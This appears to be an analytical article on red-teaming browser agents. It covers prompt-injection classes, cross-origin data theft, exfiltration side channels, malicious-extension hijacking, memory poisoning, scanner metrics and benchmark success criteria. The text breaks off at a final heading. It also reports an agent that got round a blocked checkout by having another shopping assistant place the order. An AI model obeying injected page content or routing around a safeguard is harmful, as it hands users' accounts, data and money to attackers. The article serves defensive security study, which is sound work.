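# Security red-teaming of browser agents: attack classes, success criteria and the validation of findings

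## What a browser agent is and how its security is tested

A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types or navigates to carry out a task for a user, such as comparing laptops across several shops, clearing out an inbox or ordering groceries. OpenAI (ChatGPT Atlas), Perplexity (Comet), Google (Gemini in Chrome) and Anthropic (Claude for Chrome) have all released such agents, either inside a browser of their own or as an add-on to an existing one. The agent often works in a browser where the user has already signed in to mail, shops and perhaps a bank, so it acts there with the user's authority. An outsider who gains control of the agent gains some of that authority. Red-teaming means attacking the agent to find out how an outsider might gain control of it.

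### The agent's loop

*Computer use*, Google's guide for developers who build agents on its Gemini models, describes the basic cycle. The developer's program sends the model the user's prompt and a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click, a scroll or a keystroke. If a safety check calls for confirmation, the program asks the user before carrying out the action in the browser. It then sends the model a new screenshot and the page's address. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or needs something from the user.

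Browser agents differ in what they observe. Some receive text drawn from the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's representation of the page as a tree of elements. This text is often an accessibility snapshot, a stripped-down outline of the page like those used by screen readers. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a submit button, which appears in the snapshot as a short line with its role, its name and a reference code that the agent cites to click it. Other agents receive only a picture of the page, and some receive both a picture and text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares agents that get only a screenshot with agents that also get a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and input fields.

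These differences determine which attacks can reach the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tried seven products on test pages in January and February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome picked up page elements hidden from the user, and the other five products did not. Hidden text could therefore work as a payload (the content an attacker plants to change what the agent does) against those two products, but probably not against the others. Claude for Chrome, and Atlas in the mode that lets it act on pages, could also read a password that the screen showed only as dots.

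A browser agent's actions have more serious consequences when the browser is signed in to the user's accounts. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a proposal for safer user approvals, points out that real systems keep users logged in between sessions and fill in credentials automatically, so agents routinely send mail, post and make payments under the user's identity. Many of these actions cannot be undone.

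### One channel for instructions and content

*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against screenshot-based agents, writes one turn of the loop as a formula:

$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, which combines the developer's standing instructions with the user's request; *h* is the history of earlier observations and actions; *x* is the current screenshot; and π is the model, which turns *p*, *h* and *x* into the next action *a*. The same model receives *p*, which the user wrote in part, and *x*, which may contain text written by anyone, and nothing in the formula gives one more authority than the other.

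A prompt injection is text or imagery that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives the example of a chat message that tells the model to drop its rules and reveal confidential information. An indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the agent reads while doing something else. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a summary of an online forum where an attacker has buried a command deep in a long comment thread. Most work on browser agents concerns indirect injection because the attacker needs no access to the user's computer or the agent, only a place to write where the agent will later read.

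Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database never treats submitted text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Training a model to prioritise its real instructions, or marking untrusted text as data, makes an injection less likely to work but does not rule it out. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which an attacker gets a more privileged program to act for them.

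If he is right, failed attacks can't prove that a model is immune, however many there are, and testers can only estimate how often attacks work and how much damage they do. Guarantees have to come from outside the model. For example, a defence by Zverev et al. hides untrusted content from the model and uses fixed rules to block risky actions, but it relies on website operators to label which parts of their pages are trustworthy.

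### Attack, misuse and error

People call a browser agent "unsafe" in three different situations, and a test designed for one provides little evidence about the others. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early browser agent, distinguished them by whether the website, the user or the model was "misaligned".

In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks an honest user through a website's content. This case matters most in what follows.

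When the user makes a harmful request, the agent should refuse it. OpenAI tested Operator on requests such as buying illicit goods. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, treats resisting injected instructions and refusing harmful goals as separate abilities, so an agent could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

Agents sometimes make harmful mistakes without an attacker. OpenAI ran Operator, without its safeguards, on 100 everyday prompts and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for more severe cases. In one, an agent asked to set up a restricted account on a computer switches on password logins for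 the entire machine, which weakens its security. The paper's method repeatedly rewords harmless instructions in search of failures. On operating-system tasks, it found harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of its starting variations. That isn't an everyday failure rate, but it shows that agents can do serious damage without an attacker.

Errors like this complicate security testing. Suppose a tester plants a payload meant to make the agent email a stranger, and the agent sends an email to the wrong address. The payload may have caused this, or the agent may have made a mistake, as Operator did. A control run, which repeats the task without the payload, helps distinguish the two, but a single control is weak evidence if the agent's behavior varies between runs.

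### The web's older defences

Browsers have isolated malicious sites from legitimate ones for decades, and researchers often compare attacks on agents to older web attacks. Three ideas come up repeatedly in these comparisons.

**The same-origin policy** is the browser rule that stops one origin from reading or changing another's content. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, so the http and https versions of a site are different origins. If a user has a bank open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, the attacker's page cannot read the account balance. The policy generally allows one origin to send information to another, because a ban on sending would also ban ordinary links between sites.

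**Cross-site scripting**, or XSS, gets around the rule by inserting an attacker's code into the trusted site. For example, an attacker posts a comment containing a script, and the forum stores the comment and serves it to visitors without making the script harmless. Each visitor's browser runs the script as if it were the forum's own code. According to MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, the script can do anything the site's own code can do. MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds that this includes sending the visitor's session cookies to the attacker.

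**Cross-site request forgery** (CSRF) exploits a web page's ability to send requests to other sites. In the example from MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a user who is signed in to a bank visits an attacker's page, which contains a hidden, pre-filled copy of the bank's transfer form and submits it automatically. If the browser attaches the user's login cookie, the bank accepts the request as valid and moves the money. Banks can prevent this by including an unpredictable value, called a CSRF token, in their genuine form and rejecting any request without it.

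According to Zverev and colleagues, XSS and CSRF target the website or the browser, whereas an indirect prompt injection targets the agent. The older defences therefore miss it. A forum that strips every script from its comments will still publish ordinary English sentences, and an injection can be written as one. CSRF tokens don't help either. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe cross-origin action forgery, in which a page on one site gets the agent to fill in and submit a form on another. If the agent uses the real form on the bank's real page, the token is sent with the request, and the request looks legitimate. The same-origin policy also fails to prevent this, because it governs what code in a page may do. It has never stopped a user from copying text from one tab into another, and the agent is in the user's position.

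Extending the same-origin policy to agents would prevent only some attacks. Zverev's team describe an agent that posts a user's private account details in a public comment on the same website. The policy would not block this because the details stay within one origin, yet the attacker can still read them.

### Scanners and the numbers they report

Testing by hand is slow, so much red-teaming now relies on scanners, programs that send many attacks to a target and label each one a success or a failure. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) finds that three scanners, Garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, share a common structure. Each sends adversarial prompts from an attack source to the target, uses an evaluator to judge from each response whether the attack worked, and totals the results in a report.

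All three scanners test language models by sending them prompts. If a scanner like this were used unchanged on a browser agent, its prompts would stand in for the user's requests, so it would mostly test whether the agent refuses bad ones. To test for indirect injection, the attack source has to place its payload in a page, email or advertisement and give the agent an innocent task that leads there. Evaluation is also harder than with a chatbot, because the evaluator has to judge a series of clicks and page loads instead of one piece of text, and the harm may be a change to a website rather than anything the agent wrote.

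Evaluators are of two broad kinds. Rule-based evaluators look for fixed patterns, such as a phrase that usually signals refusal. Judges are language models that read the exchange and apply written criteria. Rules take little compute and are consistent, but they fail easily. Erez and colleagues show a keyword rule scoring an attack as successful because the target had refused in words the rule did not cover.

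The headline figure in a scanner's report is usually the attack success rate, or ASR. For *N* attempts it is the mean of the evaluator's labels:

$$\text{ASR}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x_i, M(x_i))$$

In this formula, *x* is an attack, *M(x)* is the target's response to it, and *E* is the evaluator, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Replacing the evaluator can change the success rate even if every attack and response stays the same. Erez and colleagues found that the two evaluators they compared disagreed in most of the attack categories they examined.

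The attack success rate also depends on the choice of *N*. Suppose a tester tries ten payloads in each of 20 scenarios, and exactly one payload works in each of 10 scenarios, while none work in the rest. The success rate is 5% by attempt (10 out of 200) and 50% by scenario (10 out of 20). Both figures are legitimate, so anyone comparing two reports needs to know which one each report uses.

An evaluator produces a false positive when it labels a failed attack a success, and a false negative when it labels a successful attack a failure. Papers on detecting injections use these terms differently, and a false positive in them is usually a harmless page that a filter flags as hostile. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real (true positives divided by all reported positives).

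Suppose a scan makes 1,000 attempts, of which 40 succeed. The evaluator flags 30 of those 40 but also wrongly flags 50 failed attempts. The report will show 80 findings and an ASR of 8%, twice the true rate, with a precision of 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If a different evaluator flags only 20 of the 40 successes and wrongly flags 20 failures, it will report the correct ASR of 4%, but half of its findings will be false. An accurate ASR can therefore accompany a very unreliable list of findings, and engineers have to work through that list.

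### What a threat model must specify

Whether an attack "worked" also depends on what the tester assumed at the start. A threat model writes those assumptions down.

A threat model has to define what the attacker controls and knows. Zverev and colleagues allow three routes: a website that the attacker runs, a post on a site that the user trusts, and a third-party frame, such as an advertisement, inside a trusted page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists much the same three for Google's browser. *Prismata* (2026), which proposes a defence for web agents, assumes that attackers may work out the user's task by tracking them across the web and tailor the payload to it. Zverev and colleagues make a much stronger assumption, that the attacker can dictate the model's output whenever untrusted content has reached the model. Under that assumption, between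 53.2% and 73.2% of their attacks got past SOPGuard, a defence that asks the user to approve flows between origins. This is a fair test of the defence, but it doesn't measure how often a real payload would succeed against a real model.

A test has to state the user's request explicitly, because the same behaviour can be an exploit or obedience depending on the request. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner checked whether agents would act on text in a page, their prompt asked the agent to do what the page instructed. They present this as a check of basic responsiveness, and an agent that complies has arguably done what its user wanted. *Prismata* sets aside a subtler case, in which the user asks the agent to read reviews and fake ones sway the purchase, on the grounds that the agent needs that content to do its job.

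The next consideration is which sites and open tabs the agent may access, and whether the user has signed in. Zverev and colleagues assume that users hold accounts only on sites they trust. This assumption suits their design, but users may also have accounts on sites they don't trust.

Settings are the easiest detail to leave out of a test record. In tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, ChatGPT Atlas read the contents of embedded frames only when Agent Mode was on. In that mode, it saw personalised pages only after the researchers switched it to a logged-in state. Gemini in Chrome could not type into web pages in their early experiments, but an update in late January 2026, during the study, added that ability. A tester who recorded only the product's name could therefore have correctly reported either result.

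## Attack classes found in audits of real browser agents

In an audit, specialists test a particular product for flaws. Since 2025, security companies and a university group have audited most of the well-known browser agents and described about ten kinds of attack. A working demonstration proves that a product had a flaw on the day of the test, but it doesn't show how often the attack works, because auditors tend to adjust a payload until it succeeds and seldom report the failures. Some auditors also sell products that protect browsers, which gives them a reason both to search thoroughly and to describe their results in strong terms.

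The table lists the classes. The last column gives the closest attack in ordinary web security, though some of the matches are loose.

| Attack class | Where it enters | What the attacker needs | Harm | Closest older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False output | A page or file that the agent reads | A place to publish it | The user gets a false answer or recommendation | XSS that changes what a page displays |
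| Chat leak | A page or file that the agent reads | An agent that can open web addresses | Parts of the conversation reach the attacker | XSS that sends page data to the attacker |
| Cross-site theft and forged actions | A page, embedded frame, email or invitation | A user signed in elsewhere, and an agent that can read or act there | Private data leaves another site, or the agent changes something there | CSRF, except that the attacker can also read the reply |
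| Silent login | A page containing a sign-in link | An agent that opens links in the user's own session | The user enters private data into the attacker's account | Login CSRF |
| Attack through a trusted site | A comment or direct message | Permission to post or send messages there | Data held on that site leaks, and sometimes data from others | Stored XSS |
| Polluted history or memory | A page that the agent or user visits | An agent that writes to, or later consults, stored records | Incriminating entries, or false facts in later answers | Stored XSS, loosely |
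| Access to the local machine | Any content that carries an injection | An agent that can open files or local addresses | Stolen files or remote control of the computer | CSRF against programs on the user's machine |
| Deceptive page | An ordinary-looking page, such as a fake shop | A visit from the agent | Money or credentials go to a fraudster | Phishing |
| Malicious extension | Another extension in the same browser | A user who has installed it | Control of the agent, and in some products access to files or the camera | Privilege escalation |
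| Ordinary software flaw | The code around the model, or the browser engine | Knowledge of the flaw, and often an injection to reach it | A bypassed restriction or a compromised browser | The same flaw in any other program |

### Trust zones and data flows

In January 2026, after auditing several products, the security consultancy Trail of Bits published a useful way to sort the injection attacks in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The article doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders can't tell which product had which flaw or repeat the tests on the same software.

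Trail of Bits divides the system into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the model, so private data that enters the chat context usually reaches them. Browsing origins are the sites the user deals with, each holding its own private data. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's pages.

Data can move between these zones in four ways that cause trouble, mostly when they are combined. *Injection* brings outside text into the chat context, for example when the agent fetches a page or opens a PDF. *Context in* brings in private data from a site where the user has an account. *Context out* puts something from the chat context into an outside request. *Reverse context in* uses the chat context to change the user's state on a site or in the browser, for instance by signing them in or adding an entry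 to their browsing history. An agent that did none of these things would be of little use, so vendors can't simply remove them.

Injection alone can make an agent produce false output. Trail of Bits put payloads in a public note on GitHub and in a PDF, and got the agent to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or to recommend an invented company that supposedly made AI training a hundred times cheaper. The GitHub payload did more than present false information. It was written as a corporate security policy that required the agent to prefer the supplied text to outside sources, so the falsehood could affect answers to later questions. It also included an innocuous description for the agent to display if the user asked for a summary, which hid the manipulation. Trail of Bits compares the attack to reflected XSS, in which a malicious link carries a script that a badly written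 site then runs in the visitor's browser.

The payload can be invisible to people. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib report that hidden instructions reached Comet and other AI browsers through screenshots. Both work at Brave, which makes a competing browser.

Adding context out lets the attacker collect data. The agent opens a web address that contains something from the conversation, such as the user's name, and the attacker reads it in the server's log. Trail of Bits found that restrictions on where the agent could send requests were easy to get around. In one test, the agent tried to open a non-existent subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen data as the subdomain's name. The computer has to look up the name to find out that it doesn't exist, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups on the network can read it. Another test used a Google search that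 combined the data with very rare words. An attacker can monitor searches for those words through Google Search Console, which shows site owners the searches in which their pages appear.

An evaluator that checks only for requests to the attacker's own server would miss these side channels and record both attacks as failed.

### Crossing from one site to another

When an attack also uses "context in", the attacker can reach data that was never in the conversation. The payload directs the agent to a service where the user is signed in, the browser attaches the user's cookies, and the service returns the user's private page. The agent then extracts the data the attacker wants and sends it to them. One Trail of Bits payload had the agent take the user's name from a site's welcome message. Another had it search for nearby restaurants and infer the user's city from the personalised results.

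This attack can give an attacker more than CSRF does, although Trail of Bits calls the two functionally identical. The agent reads the site's reply to the forged request and can pass it on to the attacker, who couldn't read it in a CSRF attack.

A less obvious attack signs the user in to the attacker's account. Some sites let people log in by opening a one-time link from an email. Trail of Bits put a login link for an account it controlled on a malicious page, along with an injection. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link, which signed the browser in to that account. A user who doesn't notice may enter an address, a card number or a private search, which the attacker can later read from the same account. The older form of this attack is known as login CSRF. A test that looks only for data leaving the browser during the agent's run will miss the attack, because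 the user enters the data afterwards.

By August 2026, auditors were demonstrating much more than a leaked name. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes a talk at the Black Hat security conference in which Zenity Labs, a company that specialises in AI security, took over five products with ordinary content:

- **Claude in Chrome.** One prepared email was enough once the user asked for a summary of the inbox. The attack copied out the contents of Gmail, shared the victim's whole Google Drive with the attacker and took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude. It also worked in the mode where the agent asks before acting.
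- **Perplexity Comet.** A fake meeting invitation led the agent to the local file system and to an unlocked password manager. The attacker obtained the entire vault and locked the user out.
- **ChatGPT Atlas.** A link below a popular social media post led to a page that made the agent send phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account. In a second attack, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and substituted the attacker's address. OpenAI's guardrails blocked the checkout, so Atlas asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order, and it did.

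The Amazon case is the most instructive of these for a tester. The safeguard worked as intended on the action it covered, the checkout, but the agent reached the same result through a second agent. A tester who stopped once the checkout was blocked would have recorded a successful defence.

Other attacks by Zenity reached programs on the user's computer. Developer tools and database consoles often have a web interface at a local address, and browsers and programs tend to treat these addresses as trustworthy. Comet opened local addresses, and Zenity used two locally installed AI programs to gain remote control of the machine. Edge and Gemini in Chrome had protections against opening them, but Zenity bypassed these. Gemini then deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Edge corrupted a database.

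Notebookcheck doesn't report how many attempts were made. Several of the attacks have many steps, all of which have to work in the same run. The demonstrations therefore show what the agents had the access to do, but not how often an attack would succeed if an attacker sent the same email to a thousand people.

### Which agents can read across origins

Cross-site attacks depend on what the agent can read and where it can act, and products differ widely in both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven products to map these differences. They checked whether each agent reads embedded frames, other tabs, personalised pages, and text that is hidden or out of view. They also checked what actions it can take, such as typing into a form or running JavaScript, and what it remembers from one tab or chat to the next.

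To find out what an agent had read, researchers put a different fact about a fictional Alice in each place it might look. The main page said that she liked cats, a frame embedded in it said horses, and a page in another tab said koalas. The researchers then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. This method works even on products whose code outsiders can't inspect.

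| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages when the user asks | Carries chat history across tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, after an update | Yes |
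| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

The pattern is hard to explain as deliberate security decisions. Edge kept its agent out of all embedded frames, including harmless ones from the same site, but let it read every open tab without asking. Comet did the reverse for content from other origins. The agents that stayed out of all frames were stricter than the same-origin policy requires, and the others ignored the policy.

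Roesner and Kohlbrenner then built a complete data theft attack against Atlas in Agent Mode. The user opens an attacker's page that embeds a page from another origin, then asks the agent for a summary. The agent reads both pages, follows an injection on the outer page, and types its summary into a form there. The form submits itself, which sends the embedded content to the attacker's server even though the attacker's own code never reads the other origin.

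The attack also worked in the opposite direction, with a malicious frame stealing data from the page around it. This version is more worrying because advertisements are frames of this kind and appear on sites people trust. Embedding a bank's site in a malicious page is harder, because sensitive sites generally refuse to load inside other sites' frames or don't receive login cookies there. The researchers used a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end attack.

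Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access that the theft requires, but the researchers did not find an injection that worked on them. They didn't try very hard, because sophisticated injections were outside the study's aim. They conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. I think that describes the design correctly, however strong that resistance currently is.

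Unlike the other agents, Claude for Chrome ran JavaScript when asked, even inside frames from other origins. It is an extension with access to all sites. In a demonstration, instructions in an embedded frame led it to rewrite part of the surrounding page. The user had to confirm this first, and the demonstration had no working injection, so it shows what a hijacked agent could do but not that an attacker could hijack it.

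The study's design can't distinguish what an agent is unable to do from what its model refuses to do. The difference matters to defenders because a better-worded payload may get past a refusal, but no payload can extract the contents of a frame that the browser never gives the agent. Firefox clearly has an architectural limit, because the user can see the exact text that the browser sends to the model, and that text leaves out frames entirely. Copilot's replies stated that it saw no frames, but an agent's account of its own workings is weak evidence. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included framed text in early trials and later stopped, which suggests that the barrier was in the model.

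The scoring rule adds to the uncertainty. The researchers recorded a "yes" if an agent did something even once, and a "no" after at least three further attempts in fresh chats. A "yes" is therefore reliable, but an agent that complies one time in five would refuse three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the researchers could easily have recorded a "no" for an agent that sometimes complies.

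Results like these also go out of date quickly. Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* reported that the researchers considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer because their agents could do less. In their tests Copilot could not act on pages, but six months later Zenity got Edge's agent to damage a database. Either Microsoft had added abilities or Zenity tested a different mode. Atlas may no longer matter to users, since Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI would shut it down on 9 August 2026.

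### Trusted sites, history and memory

Avoiding suspicious websites offers little protection if an attacker can post on a reputable one. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent followed the injected instructions and collected contact names or snippets of other messages. It could send these out through a web request, or through Instagram's chat if it could type there. The attack resembles stored XSS, with a message in place of the script. Any site that displays user-written content could carry it.

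An attack that starts on a trusted site can also spread to other sites. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* describes how researchers at Brave hid an injection behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent went to the user's email and sent messages to an outside server.

The two cases call for different defences. Trail of Bits proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. Once the chat contains material from one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin, and once the chat contains material from several origins, the agent may send no requests. This rule would have stopped the Reddit attack when the agent tried to move to the user's email. It would not have stopped the Instagram attack if the stolen data left through Instagram's own chat. The public comment that Zverev and colleagues describe would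 also have got past the rule.

Some attacks leave traces that last beyond the visit. Certain products add the pages an agent opens to the user's browsing history, and Trail of Bits showed that a payload could use this to fill the history with illegal sites. This harms the user's reputation, or perhaps their legal position. Zenity found another attack, which it calls HistoryFixing, that uses an old browser trick to plant false history entries. The agent later reads these as facts about the user. Notebookcheck says the entries stay until someone deletes them by hand, so the harm could come weeks after the injection.

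Chat memory offers a similar route that doesn't require an injection. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet what it knew about Alice, and it listed animals from pages on different sites as though the pages were equally reliable. In their example of an attack, a phishing page gives a false telephone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognise the page as fraudulent at the time, but lose track of where the number came from and repeat it weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank. The researchers showed that three products combined information in this way, which meets the preconditions for the bank attack. They did not carry out the attack itself, so it remains a plausible risk.

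### Pages that deceive without giving orders

The bank example belongs to a wider class of attacks in which a page misleads the agent with false information or a manipulative design, as it would a careless person, but contains no instructions for it. Alger (2025), in *Agentic AI Browsers Exploited by “PromptFix” Trick Technique*, reports research by Guardio Labs in which agents on routine errands such as shopping could end up at malicious pages or lookalike shops. The same research used a fake CAPTCHA, an imitation of the test that sites use to tell people from bots, with instructions for the agent embedded in it. The fake CAPTCHA is prompt injection, unlike the lookalike shops, which only have to copy real ones convincingly.

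Defences against injection don't help much against deception. They try to stop the model from treating page content as an instruction, but a fake shop works when the model correctly treats the content as data and believes it. Deception is also harder to score. If an agent buys from a fake shop, the tester has to decide whether the page was an attack on the agent or the agent was bad at shopping, since people fall for such shops too. A fair test would compare the agent with human shoppers and with its own behaviour on an honest shop. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite separate 2026 studies of social engineering and of "dark patterns" (designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make), but the product audits have covered deception much less than injection.

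BioShocking, an attack named by the browser security company LayerX, falls somewhere between deception and injection. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle and asked six agents to solve it: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and the Claude extension for Chrome. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, so an agent given a simple sum could progress only by answering it incorrectly. Once the agent had accepted these rules, the game told it to open another address on the same site and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected the browser to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the agent copied login credentials, which it then handed over as the last move of the game. All six agents did this without objecting.

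LayerX argues that the agents came to treat everything as part of a fiction in which their safety rules no longer applied. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because LayerX describes no control run in which a page without the rigged sums asks the agent to copy the same text. The redirect might have been the main cause, since the agent opened an address on the game's site and may never have recognized that it had arrived somewhere private. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the credentials were a harmless plain-text file in a test environment.

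The user asked the agent to play the game, which involves following the game's instructions, so a defence that rejected every instruction on the page would make the task impossible. The defence has to detect when a move in the game becomes a theft, and the change of site is probably the best clue. LayerX recommends that the browser ask for confirmation before the agent reads anything in a signed-in account, which would catch this case however the page had framed it.

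LayerX submitted its findings to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, and they became public in June 2026. Some of the results were therefore about eight months old by then, and according to LayerX, OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas.

### Malicious extensions

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to the browser, such as an ad blocker. In September 2026 Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed BragJack, a set of attacks in which one malicious extension takes over the AI features of five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) attributes the attacks to a design that the products share. Each has a part inside the browser that can see the screen or take actions, and a part on the company's servers that decides what to do. The part inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted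 web page, which for Chrome is Gemini's own site.

Extensions can't command the browser directly, but they can change web pages. BragJack used two common permissions, one for altering pages and one for altering network traffic, to insert its own code into the trusted page. The code could then issue commands as if it were the vendor. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) gives the technique's name as "Prompt Forcing" and distinguishes it from prompt injection. The instruction arrives through the channel reserved for real instructions, so the model isn't mistaking data for an instruction. Training a model to ignore instructions in web content would therefore not prevent the attack, and a red team that only planted payloads in pages would miss it.

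Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the Chrome flaw to Google in October 2025 and has published its own account of it. Unit 42 explains that the flaw counts as privilege escalation, in which a program gains powers it was never granted. An extension is allowed to alter Gemini's site in an ordinary tab, which gives it no special powers. But when the same site loads in Chrome's Gemini panel, the browser gives it access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. Code that an extension inserted there inherited all of this access, and the user only had to open the panel for this to happen.

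In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the agent. Comet was the worst case, because the extension could also read local files, take screenshots and list the sites that the user had visited. In Chrome, the extension could not direct the agent, but it could read files and switch on the camera and microphone. Google and Microsoft fixed their products, and both flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The only source for the other three findings is Forever Security's own account.

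How much an attacker gains depends on what the malicious extension could already do. An extension with permission to change every page can read a user's mail whenever it is open in a tab, without an agent's help. An agent gives even that extension new access if it can reach files or the camera, and any successful attack gives new access to an extension with few permissions. Auditors have reported two attacks of this last kind against Claude's extension. *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (IANS, 2026) reports LayerX's discovery that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could feed Claude's extension malicious instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in July. Claude's extension started any of nine built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that a person had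 made it. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had turned on the setting that lets Claude act without asking.

All of these attacks require the user to have installed the malicious extension, so security teams have often given extension flaws a low priority. Unit 42 argues that this is a mistake for AI browsers. Malicious extensions regularly get into official stores, and criminals have also bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent harmful updates to their existing users.

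### Flaws in the surrounding code

Some weaknesses in browser agents are plain programming errors. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) did a white-box analysis of Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, reading its source code as well as running it. This method avoids the ambiguity in the University of Washington study, because auditors can check the code to see whether a limit exists outside the model.

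Browser Use did have such a limit. A user could give it a list of approved domains, and the program checked each address against the list before opening it. A web address can include a username and password, separated by a colon, before the name of the site. The program mistook the text before that colon for the domain, so an attacker could put an approved domain in place of the username. The address would pass the check, and the browser would go to the site named later in it, which could be the attacker's or a private service on the user's own machine.

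The researchers rated the flaw, CVE-2025-47241, 9.3 out of 10 for severity and describe the check as the project's only security mechanism. To exploit the flaw, an attacker still has to get the agent to open the address, and prompt injection is the natural way to do that. In principle, architectural limits are stronger than refusals, but only if the code that enforces them is correct.

Their other main finding, with a score of 8.8 and no CVE number, was that an injection could steal stored credentials. To keep passwords from the model, Browser Use shows it placeholders and swaps in the real password when the model produces an action that contains a placeholder. But the model still controls where the password is entered. If an injection causes it to enter the placeholder on the wrong site, the program will fill in the password there. The list of approved domains could have limited this, but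 the researchers found no sign that the developers had connected it to the placeholder mechanism.

Browser Use also made injections more likely to succeed by putting text from web pages at the end of the prompt, since language models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a prompt than to the middle. Mudryi and colleagues expect closed products to have similar weaknesses because their architecture is similar. That is reasonable for the handling of prompts and passwords, but less so for the domain check, where the flaw was a mistake in a few lines of Browser Use 0.1.44.

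The underlying browser can also have flaws. Most AI browsers build on Chromium, the open-source engine behind Chrome, and their makers have to adopt its security fixes as they appear. Trail of Bits says that many are weeks or months behind. An injection could then send the agent to a page that exploits a flaw Google has already fixed in Chrome, letting the attacker go from misleading the model to controlling the browser. Trail of Bits did not test this chain and gives no version numbers. Testers can easily check for the delay without attacking the model, by comparing a product's engine version with Chromium's list of releases.

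## How benchmarks define a successful attack

Unlike an audit, a benchmark puts agents through a fixed set of attacks, usually on private copies of websites, and counts failed attacks as well as successful ones. Success therefore has to be defined in advance, and definitions vary widely between benchmarks. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 42 attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 by two criteria and got success rates of 81% and 0%.

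Benchmarks differ in how much an agent must do before an attack counts as successful. The weakest criteria require only that the agent mention the payload or print a phrase from it. Stronger ones require the agent to start following the payload, to reach a page that the attacker controls, or to click or type there. The strongest require the agent to complete the attacker's goal, for example by deleting a project or sending out a private file.

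Evtimov and colleagues reject the weakest criterion for a successful attack. They accept that an agent should not follow any injected instruction, but they doubt that printing "I have been pwned" harms anyone. An agent that warns its user about a suspicious comment will probably repeat part of it, so an evaluator that searched the reply for the attacker's phrase would count the warning as a successful attack even though the defence worked.

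### Starting on the attacker's goal and finishing it

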